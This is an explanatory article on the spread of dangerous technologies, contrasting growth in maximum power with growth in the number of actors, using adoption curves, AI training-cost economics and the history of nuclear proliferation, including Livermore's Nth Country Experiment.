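# How dangerous technology spreads to many actors, and how its spread differs from its growth in power

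## Two ways a technology grows: more power and more users

Technology diffusion is the spread of an invention from the people who first have it to others. When the invention is a weapon, or could serve as one, security specialists usually call this proliferation. For most of the later twentieth century, that word meant the spread of nuclear weapons from state to state. Writers on global catastrophic risk, the study of events that could do enormous harm worldwide, now also use it for the spread of biological tools, drones, hacking software and artificial intelligence (AI).

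A dangerous technology can grow in two ways. Its best version can become more powerful, as when physicists design a larger bomb. It can also reach more people without becoming more powerful, as when a machine that only governments could afford becomes cheap enough for a household. The two often happen together, and people call both "progress", but they have different causes and respond to different controls. A treaty that caps the size of bombs doesn't stop a second country from building a small one, and export licences don't stop a laboratory that already has the technology from making a more powerful version.

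### Frontier, access and lag

The *capability frontier* is the most that any version of a technology can do at a given time. *Access* is the number of actors (people, firms, groups or states) that can obtain a fixed level of capability at a price they can afford. *Lag* is the time between the first actor reaching a capability and a specified wider group obtaining it.

The speed of the world's fastest computer is a frontier, and a single new machine can advance it even if nobody else buys a computer that year. The number of people who own a computer that can do at least a trillion calculations a second is a measure of access, and it can rise for years while the speed record stays the same. The lag might run from the year the first supercomputer reached a trillion calculations a second to the year half the households in some country owned a machine that fast. The lag is shorter for university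 laboratories than for households, so a figure for lag means little unless the group is specified.

Access is defined at a fixed level of performance. The number of people who own "a modern computer" is a poor measure of spread, because a modern computer does more each year and the count mixes the two kinds of growth. When computing gets cheaper, some buyers get the old performance for less money (the access effect) and others spend the same money on more performance (the performance effect). Access doesn't measure competence, since many people own computers that they could not use to do anything difficult.

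### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal period. The pace is usually given as a doubling time, which is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) years for something that grows by a fraction r each year, where ln is the natural logarithm. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) puts the historical growth of computing power at 60% a year, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months. This is a version of Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. CITP puts the total improvement over several decades at roughly ten-billion-fold, which takes about 33 doublings, or some fifty years.

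Exponential growth can be slow. A town that grows by 1% a year grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined, so a quantity can look negligible for a long time and then become significant within a few doublings.

The frontier of a technology's power and the number of people with access to it can both grow exponentially, and their doubling times need not be related. When people speak of a technology's "exponential distribution", they mean its rapid spread to more users, not the probability distribution of that name.

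Growth in a measured quantity is also a poor guide to growth in its effects. Princeton CITP points out that ten billion times more computing has not made people ten billion times happier, because people do not value computing for its own sake and have to find ways of turning it into things they do value. Likewise, a computer twice as fast is not twice as dangerous, and the most advanced version of a technology may improve quickly on some technical scale while the damage it can do grows slowly or in sudden steps.

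### Why the access curve flattens

The number of users often grows almost exponentially at first because existing users help to create new ones. They show the technology to neighbours, and their purchases pay for larger factories and lower prices. While users are few and many people have yet to hear of it, each user brings in new ones at a roughly constant rate. Later, more and more of the neighbours already own it, so growth slows and the total levels off near the number of people who would ever want it. A graph of the total over time looks like a stretched S.

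The simplest mathematical model of this spread is the logistic curve. If N is the number of users, K the largest number there could ever be, and r the early growth rate, then the number of new users per year is r × N × (1 − N/K). While N is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. The number of new users per year peaks when N reaches half of K, then falls towards zero as N approaches K.

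Suppose that a million people could ever want some device, that 1,000 own it today, and that ownership at first doubles every year. After five years the logistic curve gives about 31,000 owners, and unchecked doubling would give 32,000. After ten years the figures are about 506,000 and 1,024,000. After fifteen the logistic curve gives 970,000, while unchecked doubling would give nearly 33 million, far more than the million people who could want the device.

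Two researchers gave this pattern its standard form. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted the users of a new product or practice by how early they adopted it, from "innovators" to "laggards". He described adoption times as roughly bell-shaped, with a few people early, most in the middle and a few late, so the total number of users over time follows an S-curve. In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of sales of household durables in which some people buy because of outside influences such as advertising, and others imitate existing owners. The number of new buyers in a period is (p + q × N/K) × (K − N), where N is the number of owners so far, K is the eventual total, p is the strength of outside influence and q is the strength of imitation. If p is zero, the formula reduces to the logistic curve. If p is above zero, sales start out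 slow and fairly steady, then grow almost exponentially once imitation outweighs advertising.

The ceiling on the number of owners of a dangerous technology is almost impossible to estimate from the early part of the growth curve. In the example above, a ceiling of ten million instead of one million would give about 31,900 owners after five years instead of 31,000, a difference no survey could reliably detect. The ceiling can also rise if the price falls or people find a new use for the technology. An eventual plateau is reassuring only if it is low enough. If a thousand owners of some device would already be too many, it hardly matters that growth will slow at half a million.

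A technology's spread ends when there are no non-users left to adopt it. Growth in its maximum power doesn't have that limit, but it can also stall, for example if it reaches a physical limit or if no one is willing to pay for the next step any longer.

### Four combinations

Since the two kinds of growth are separate, a technology can show either, both or neither.

| | Few holders | Many holders |
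|---|---|---|
| **Power up** | Hydrogen bombs: far stronger than the first atomic bombs, and only a few states have them | AI models: the best keep improving, and anyone can download the parameters of many others |
| **Power modest or static** | Crewed Moon landings: one country made six, from 1969 to 1972, and no crew has landed since | Small drones: short range and light loads, but any shopper can buy one |

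The placings are rough and depend on the period. The hydrogen bomb is in the top row because it greatly increased explosive power in the 1950s, though its designers have had little reason to make it bigger since. Individual drones have improved a good deal, but they are a security problem mainly because so many people can get them. The Moon landings show that neither power nor the number of users has to rise. After 1972 the United States gave up the rockets and their production lines, and the number of countries able to land a crew fell from one to none.

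The difference matters because power determines how bad an event can be, while spread determines how many chances there are for one. If a single government has a weapon that could kill millions, the risk depends on that government's decisions and accidents. If a million people have a device that could kill ten, there will be many crimes and accidents, but none will be a catastrophe on its own. The catastrophic threshold is the level of capability above which one actor or small group could cause mass harm. Once a technology passes it, spreading the technology to more actors adds chances of catastrophe. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft by Shovelain and Turchin (2018), models the two kinds of growth separately, with one curve for the number of agents who have a technology and another for its danger, defined as the yearly probability that any one agent causes a catastrophe.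 The model therefore tracks the chance of a catastrophe but treats its size as fixed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns a case that combines both kinds of growth, a discovery that puts mass destruction within easy reach of many people.

### The first warnings

This worry took its present form around 2000, when several writers argued that the next dangerous technologies would not stay with governments the way nuclear weapons largely had.

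Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, brought the argument to a wide public in the magazine *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies that he expected to dominate the twenty-first: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required, "at least for a time", raw materials that were practically unobtainable and information that governments protected. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy wrote that the new technologies would not need large facilities or rare materials, and that their accidents and abuses were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

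Joy's essay describes both kinds of growth without separating them. His claim about individuals and small groups concerns access. His other main point, that engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves whereas a bomb goes off only once, concerns power, meaning how far the damage from one release could extend. The two merge in his forecast that by 2030 manufacturers would probably be able to mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as a desktop machine from 2000. (Doubling every 18 months for thirty years gives a factor of just over a million.) The weakest step in his argument is the sentence "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", which assumes that anyone who has the information can also do the work. Joy came close to this problem when he remarked that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with home-made bombs, had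 trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist.

Three years later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, warned of "terror, error, and environmental disaster" in *Our final hour* (2003), the American edition of *Our Final Century*. An abstract of the book credits him with the view that humanity has only an even chance of surviving the century. His own account is milder. In a talk that appeared in the New Statesman (2014), he said that he had not thought people would wipe themselves out, but had thought they would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, summarising a Reuters story, has Rees putting the odds of an apocalyptic disaster at about 50%, up from 20% a century earlier, and holding that an innocent error or a "single malevolent individual" could cause one. The point about a single individual concerns spread, but the odds do not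 separate the risk due to spread from the risk due to growing power.

*Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*, a review of Rees's book in the South China Morning Post, described the world after the Soviet Union with an image borrowed from James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, in which the dragon was dead and the jungle was full of poisonous snakes. The image fits the distinction well, because one holder of great power gave way to many holders of less. Rees argued that these lesser powers might become as deadly as the great one.

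According to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Rees bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020, and said that he hoped to lose. UnHerd reports that in 2017 he bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would lead to a million casualties in a single event, within six months starting no later than the end of 2020. People later argued over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory, and The Spectator Australia (2024) reported in December 2024 that the two men were to settle at the end of that month. Whoever wins, the bet is a poor test of spread. Rees would win if the cause were an accident in one well-funded state laboratory or an attack by a lone extremist, but only the attack would show that the capability had reached individuals. Rees's (2021) article on the wager, *Martin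 Rees and Steven Pinker*, opens with the benefits of biomedicine and of better health generally, including seven years added to average life expectancy in a quarter of a century. Those benefits are a large part of why few people want to stop the science from spreading.

The third early version, about computing power, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that Moore's law keeps increasing the computing power available to people who search blindly for a working AI, and so reduces the "technical brilliance required" to wipe out the human species. He explained the reasoning more fully in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He proposed asking how much understanding an AI's builders need, rather than the usual question of how much hardware it needs, and argued that the understanding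 required falls as hardware improves, because brute force can substitute for insight. His extreme example was natural selection, which produced intelligence through vast trial and error with no understanding at all. Better hardware gives no obvious help in making an AI safe, however, so it makes it easier to build an AI that isn't safe.

Yudkowsky doubted that controls on hardware could prevent AI permanently, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Nuclear controls work mainly on plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas the raw materials of AI were already in watches and dishwashers. He did allow that regulators could control a small set of extremely expensive machines. He expected that AI would still be hard to build when someone first succeeded, because some party would make a tremendous effort as soon as that was enough, so he was not predicting that an amateur would get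 there first. Joy and Rees worried partly about malice, but the builder in Yudkowsky's argument need not intend any harm.

A one-line version of the idea is better known than the chapter. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* credits Yudkowsky with "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, and treats it as a joke on Moore's original. Taken literally, the law describes pure spread, because the harm stays fixed and only the number of people able to cause it changes. A steady fall in the required IQ does not produce a steady rise in that number. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if the threshold started at 160, about one person in 32,000 would clear it. Fifteen years later, with the threshold at 150, it would be one in 2,300, and after thirty years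 one in 260. The number grows quickly at first, then more and more slowly in proportion, and levels off once the threshold is well below the average, which gives another S-curve. The law is a poor forecast, since intelligence is seldom the only obstacle, and a person clever enough to design a weapon may still be unable to pay for one.

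## How falling cost multiplies the actors who can afford a capability

Cost is often the first obstacle to acquiring a dangerous technology, and it tends to fall. Researchers have worked out the consequences of falling costs most fully for AI, where the cost of reaching a given result has dropped quickly and people have recorded the decline.

Developers *train* an AI model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does a task well enough. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which specialists call *compute*. More compute usually gives a better model if there is enough data, but it costs money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines who can reach which level of performance as the same amount of money buys more.

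### One shift, read two ways

Let i be the amount an actor spends on training compute and p the performance of the resulting model on some direct measure, such as how often it labels a photograph correctly. Then p = f(i), where f depends on two factors. Hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, determines how much compute the actor gets for i. Algorithmic efficiency, the quality of the training methods, determines how well a model trained with that compute performs. Chip makers improve the first and researchers improve the second, so f improves over time, and the same i gives a higher p next year than this year.

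On a graph of performance against spending, f is a rising curve, and an improvement in efficiency shifts the whole curve. The new curve reaches any given level of performance at a lower cost, which is the access effect, and gives higher performance for any given budget, which is the performance effect. Because one shift produces both effects, an improvement that makes an old capability cheaper for small actors normally makes a better one available to large actors at the same time.

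The performance and access effects come from an earlier paper about data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). It defines f(d) as the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d, and assumes that more data always helps. A more efficient method makes d examples worth a larger number, g(d), so performance becomes f(g(d)). Because g(d) is greater than d and f is increasing, f(g(d)) is greater than f(d), which is the performance effect. For the access effect, suppose that g is continuous. Then some amount d′ smaller than d is worth at least d under the new method, so f(g(d′)) is at least f(d), and the actor gets the old performance with less data. The proof assumes little more than that increasing the input improves the output, so Pilz and colleagues could replace data with money.

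Tucker and colleagues also considered misuse, noting that fake videos of real people would be much less disruptive if making one took thousands of hours of footage of the victim. By 2020, one system could work from as few as 32 video frames.

Pilz and colleagues illustrated their model with three kinds of actor whose budgets stay fixed. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller company makes sizeable investments without trying to lead, and a compute-limited actor, perhaps an individual or an academic group, has little to spend. "Capability X" is something a model can do once its performance passes a certain level. At the start, nobody can train such a model. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X. *What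 Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor reaches by the time the company reaches X. Heim and Pilz call the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", which is a lag in the sense used here.

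In this model, performance is a technical score that tends to rise smoothly, while a capability is a real-world task that a system can do, and it may appear abruptly. An analyst could therefore know the cost curve exactly and still not know when an actor will gain the dangerous Capability X, because nobody has determined in advance what score it requires.

### How fast the number of actors grows

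The curves in that paper are conceptual and have no numbers. A simple calculation can add some, using figures invented for illustration. The calculation is not specific to AI.

Suppose that the cost of a fixed capability starts at C and falls exponentially at rate g, so that after t years it is C × e^(−gt). If the cost falls tenfold each year, g is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Suppose also that the number of actors with a budget of at least B is proportional to B^(−a), where a determines how quickly that number rises as B gets smaller. If a is 1, ten times as many actors can spend $10 million as can spend $100 million. If a is 0.5, only about three times as many can.

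The number of actors who can afford the capability is then proportional to the cost raised to the power −a. As the cost falls exponentially at rate g, this number grows exponentially at rate a × g.

Suppose ten actors can afford a capability that costs $100 million, and the number who can afford it is proportional to 1/cost^a. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it reaches $100,000 after three years, and the number of actors rises to 10,000 if a = 1 or about 316 if a = 0.5. If the cost falls only threefold a year, the numbers after three years are 270 and about 52. An analyst who knows exactly how fast the cost is falling can therefore misjudge the number of actors with access by a factor of about thirty if they misjudge how money is distributed among them.

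The power law can't hold at very low prices. Once almost anyone can afford a capability, a further price cut adds almost nobody, so the count levels off as adoption S-curves do. The calculation also includes actors who could pay for the capability but don't want it.

The same assumptions give the date at which a budget B becomes large enough. Setting C × e^(−gt) equal to B and solving for t gives t = ln(C/B) ÷ g. Someone with $10,000 can afford a capability that costs $100 million today after 4 years if the cost falls tenfold a year, and after about 8.4 years if it falls threefold. Because the formula is logarithmic, each tenfold reduction in budget adds the same wait, which is one year at the faster rate and 2.1 years at the slower.

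The lag between two actors with budgets B₁ and B₂ is therefore ln(B₁/B₂) ÷ g, which does not depend on the starting cost C. As long as budgets stay fixed, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's money can afford any capability three years after the leader if its cost falls tenfold a year, and 6.3 years after if it falls threefold a year.

### What has happened to the cost of training

The standard example is an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories. According to Pilz and colleagues, training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. Language models show a similar trend. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.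 The evidence for this second case is Mosaic's own claim, and Mosaic had a training service to sell.

Part of the fall comes from hardware. The price performance of the chips that researchers use for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4 times a year. The rest comes from better methods, and estimates of their contribution vary. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the series to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months around that estimate, so the true rate could be anything from 1.4 to 8 times a year. Progress is also uneven. Pilz, Heim and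 Brown (2025) point out in the conference version of their paper that algorithmic gains usually arrive as separate inventions, and the smooth curve is drawn through them afterwards.

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, the one usually cited for language models, is that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates this as a 2.83-fold gain per year and a 22,000-fold gain in total. In a worked example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a gain of about threefold a year reduces the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train a model from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 two years later.

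More recent figures are mostly higher and vary more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 6 for modern models, with a warning that all such growth rates are very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from a December 2025 post by Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

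The table uses the time-to-afford formula to show how much the wait depends on the choice of algorithmic estimate. It gives the time until an actor with $10,000 can afford a capability that costs $100 million to train today, combining each estimate with a hardware gain of 1.4 times a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Total fall in cost per year | Years until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 8.9 |
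| 3 times | 4.2 times | 6.4 |
| 6 times | 8.4 times | 4.3 |
| 60 times | 84 times | 2.1 |

A government that wanted to prepare for the arrival of such a capability would have either most of a decade or about two years.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some track the compute needed to reach a fixed error in predicting text, and others the compute needed to reach a fixed score on tests of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one common scale and calculates progress in two ways. The first takes a level of ability and finds later models that match it with less compute, which measures the access effect directly. The second takes a fixed amount of compute and finds how much the ability it can produce rises each year, which is the performance effect. This second calculation gives 0.1 to 1.6 units of the scale a year, with a median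 of about 0.4. According to the paper, careless use of its method could show a 5¹²-fold improvement in a year, or about 244 million-fold. The estimates suggest that training costs for a fixed result have fallen several-fold each year for a decade, but they vary too widely to show whether the yearly factor is nearer to three or to ten.

### Where the simple model breaks

Pilz and colleagues say they assumed, for simplicity, that every actor's budget stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. All three assumptions are false. The third matters most for spread, because anyone can download an open-weight model without paying for its training, and thieves can steal a private one. Copying differs enough from falling cost to need separate treatment.

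Budgets have grown. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and while GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that companies put the whole saving from better methods into training smarter models, and spend more than before, because a more intelligent system is so valuable (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

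In the lag formula, a leader who spends more raises B₁ while B₂ stays fixed, so the lag gets longer with each new capability. Whether leaders can keep increasing their spending is an economic question. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares a model of the profit-maximising budget with the actual trend, in which the compute of large training runs grows fivefold a year while hardware improves 1.37 times and algorithms 3 times. Under most of the assumptions it tries, companies are increasing their compute too fast to maximise profit. The trend makes commercial sense only if customers' willingness to pay falls off very little as quality rises. If investors lose patience, the leaders' budgets will level off and the lag will stop growing.

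Actors also benefit unequally from efficiency gains, partly because companies keep them secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery by rivals. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outsiders do. For a small actor, the relevant g is the rate at which costs fall for the methods and hardware it can get. If secrecy halves that rate, every waiting time in the table doubles.

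Even published methods may help richer actors more. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the techniques behind successive language models and tested several on a model of about 165 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Three techniques that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Techniques that only help at large scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, above all the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also presents evidence that two scale-dependent changes, the move to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

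If this is right, the curve f has shifted much more at its expensive end than at its cheap end, and a formula with a single g underestimates the wait for individuals. Josephson cautions that the model was very small and that the team sorted the techniques partly from the literature, without testing each one at several sizes. A medium-sized company can still gain a great deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to the best chips, used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a Llama model. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

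Performance ceilings have the opposite effect and favour small actors. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more. A ceiling can also be practical. An app that only has to recognise twenty spoken commands is no more useful with a model that also understands rare words. Near a ceiling the curve f is flat, so an upward shift hardly helps the leader. The leftward shift helps everyone else as much as before, so small actors catch up.

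A ceiling therefore lets more actors have the best version of a dangerous capability and prevents defenders from staying ahead of attackers by having a better model. Pilz and colleagues think that large investors might still defend by running many more copies of their models, but that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have the advantage whatever the defender does.

Leaders can also profit from a very small margin. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as share trading and litigation, being slightly better may be worth nearly as much as being far better. Tucker and colleagues add that some products are worthless below a performance threshold. Self-driving cars, for example, become a mass product only when they are good enough, so an efficiency gain that lifts two companies over the threshold and leaves the rest below it will concentrate the market.

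### Do small developers catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will fade even if they keep raising their budgets. They compare a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

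They measure performance by *loss*, a score for how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Experiments have shown that loss follows a regular curve, L = A × C^(−α) + L₀, where C is effective compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are constants. They take α to be 0.155. Ten times the compute then removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor. After t years, the gap between the two developers is

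A × C₀^(−α) × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)),

where C₀ is the compute that both started with. The gap is zero at the start. It opens because the leader's term shrinks faster, and then it closes because both terms are heading for zero.

With the paper's constants, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the leader is by then paying roughly $340 million for a training run and the meek developer still $1,000. After twenty years it is about 0.01. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves the peak to nine or ten years, so it is much less certain when the gap peaks than that it grows and then shrinks.

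The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models within a fixed, low price range for running them were quickly converging on the best models overall, but that is weak evidence of what a small developer can train. They had no figures on training compute, so they used the number of parameters instead. On that measure, the gap in scores on a set of exam questions looked constant or growing, and at its widest, in 2023 and 2024, it did not fit their equation's prediction. They call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument covers models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because the floor in the equation is a limit on predicting human text, and such models may learn things that no human text contains.

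Their conclusion seems to contradict that of Pilz and colleagues, who expect large investors to keep a lead "absent a ceiling on absolute performance". But Pilz and colleagues add that quickly diminishing returns would act much like a ceiling. The two groups agree that f shifts but disagree about how flat it is at the top, which depends on what one measures.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT laboratory as the "meek models" paper, proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, as a score out of 100 does, the performance gap between a fixed budget and an exponentially growing one always closes eventually. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm grows very slowly. Raising compute a million-fold, from 10²⁰ to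 10²⁶ operations, increases it only from 3.83 to 4.09. The paper calls measures on which the gap closes "meek" and the others "mighty".

The same ability can be measured on a scale that has a ceiling or on one that may not. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so small budgets have caught up in how often a program beats humans, but a program that plays better against other programs may always be possible. Another widely used measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. In a stylised projection by Fogelson and colleagues, a leader keeps its advantage in task length, but on tasks of any fixed length its advantage in success rate opens and then closes, because neither developer can do better than 100%. Halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, so a user who needs a failure rate of one in a million has reason to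 pay the leader for a long time, while a user content with one in a hundred does not.

Fogelson and colleagues also accept that even on a "meek" measure the gap may widen for years before it closes, and that secret methods would make it close later. They argue that secrecy could not keep the gap from closing unless shared progress stopped completely.

The performance gap between a leading developer and a small one is the wrong measure of who can cause mass harm, because it can shrink while the small developer falls further behind in time. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, the small developer needs 5.8 years to reach the effective compute that the leader has after three, and 9.7 years to reach what the leader has after five. The lag grows from 2.8 years to 4.7 while the gap in loss shrinks. If progress continues, the small developer still reaches every level that the leader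 has passed.

Some harms depend mostly on whether a model passes a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give two examples, reliably automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. A model far above the level may be little more dangerous than one just above it, and a developer with a fixed budget eventually reaches the level, so restricting that developer's compute delays it. Other harms can grow with no obvious limit, as attackers hit more targets at once, move faster, or adapt better when defenders respond. For these harms, the richest developers may keep their advantage indefinitely, and how much a small developer can do depends on how good its opponents' models are.

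## Spread held back by scarce material: nuclear weapons

Estimating when a buyer can afford a capability only makes sense if someone will sell it. Nobody openly sells the material at the core of a nuclear weapon, and nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than they grew in power.

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful. Maximum yield doubled almost twelve times in sixteen years, or about once every 17 months. The number of states with nuclear weapons doubled twice in the same period, from one to four. Yields then stopped rising, while the number of states with nuclear weapons kept rising slowly.

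### Who has had nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The table gives the main dates on which states acquired weapons, gave them up, or stopped trying to build them.

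| Date | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | First test and first use |
| 1949 | Soviet Union | First test (Russia kept the arsenal after 1991) |
| 1952 | United Kingdom | First test |
| 1960 | France | First test |
| 1964 | China | First test |
| Late 1960s | Israel | First weapons, which it does not publicly acknowledge |
| Late 1960s | Sweden | End of its weapons research |
| 1974 | India | Test of a device it called peaceful, with weapons tests in 1998 |
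| About 1980 | South Africa | First of six weapons, all dismantled by the early 1990s |
| 1991 | Iraq | End of its covert programme after the Gulf War |
| Early 1990s | Argentina and Brazil | End of limited programmes |
| 1991–1996 | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Inheritance of Soviet weapons, then their transfer to Russia |
| 1998 | Pakistan | First tests, after a programme that began in the 1970s |
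| 2003 | Libya | Surrender of its programme |
| 2006 | North Korea | First test |

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, counts South Africa as the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it controlled. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil, but Moscow kept control of them. He also lists Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among the states that explored the idea of a weapon and went no further. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no other state has joined them since 2006.

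### Kennedy's forecast

At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that without a treaty to ban nuclear tests there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons.

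Kennedy didn't explain where his numbers came from, but a simple extrapolation gives almost the same ones. The number of nuclear powers had doubled twice between 1945 and 1960, or once every seven and a half years. At that rate there would have been ten in 1970 and sixteen in 1975. The true figure for 1975 was six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had not yet built an arsenal.

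His warning was conditional, so he deserves some of the credit for its not coming true. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and negotiations on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed. But the test ban can't explain much of the difference between what he warned of and what happened, since France and China stayed out of it and any signatory could still test underground.

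Kennedy also saw why more powerful weapons and more countries holding them are different dangers. He said a newcomer might test ten or fifteen times and end up with a weapon far weaker than the megaton bombs of the day but two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, "and that was dreadful enough". A state can therefore become able to cause a catastrophe without coming close to building the most powerful weapons.

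### Knowledge without material: the Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, in 1960, American analysts began to write about the "Nth country". The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to find out how far secrecy about weapon design held such countries back. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, has released what survives of the reports.

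In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a "credible" design for a nuclear weapon. A small number of such weapons had to be enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use only published literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated in writing with the committee that supervised them, so that they could not tell from anyone's reactions whether they were on the right track.

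They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers said a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden finished the design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, and went through a hypothetical test of it in April 1967. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapon designer, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

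The experiment tested only the design, which experts who already knew how to design a weapon judged on paper. Nobody built it. Frank put the recruits in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He also thought the practical understanding needed to make a weapon was much harder to pass on than blueprints. But the experiment is strong evidence that even in the 1960s, secrecy could not keep a capable state from finding a workable design.

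Material was a much larger obstacle than the design, which three people had produced. According to a cost estimate in the project's summary report, the major expense would be producing plutonium. The necessary plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people.

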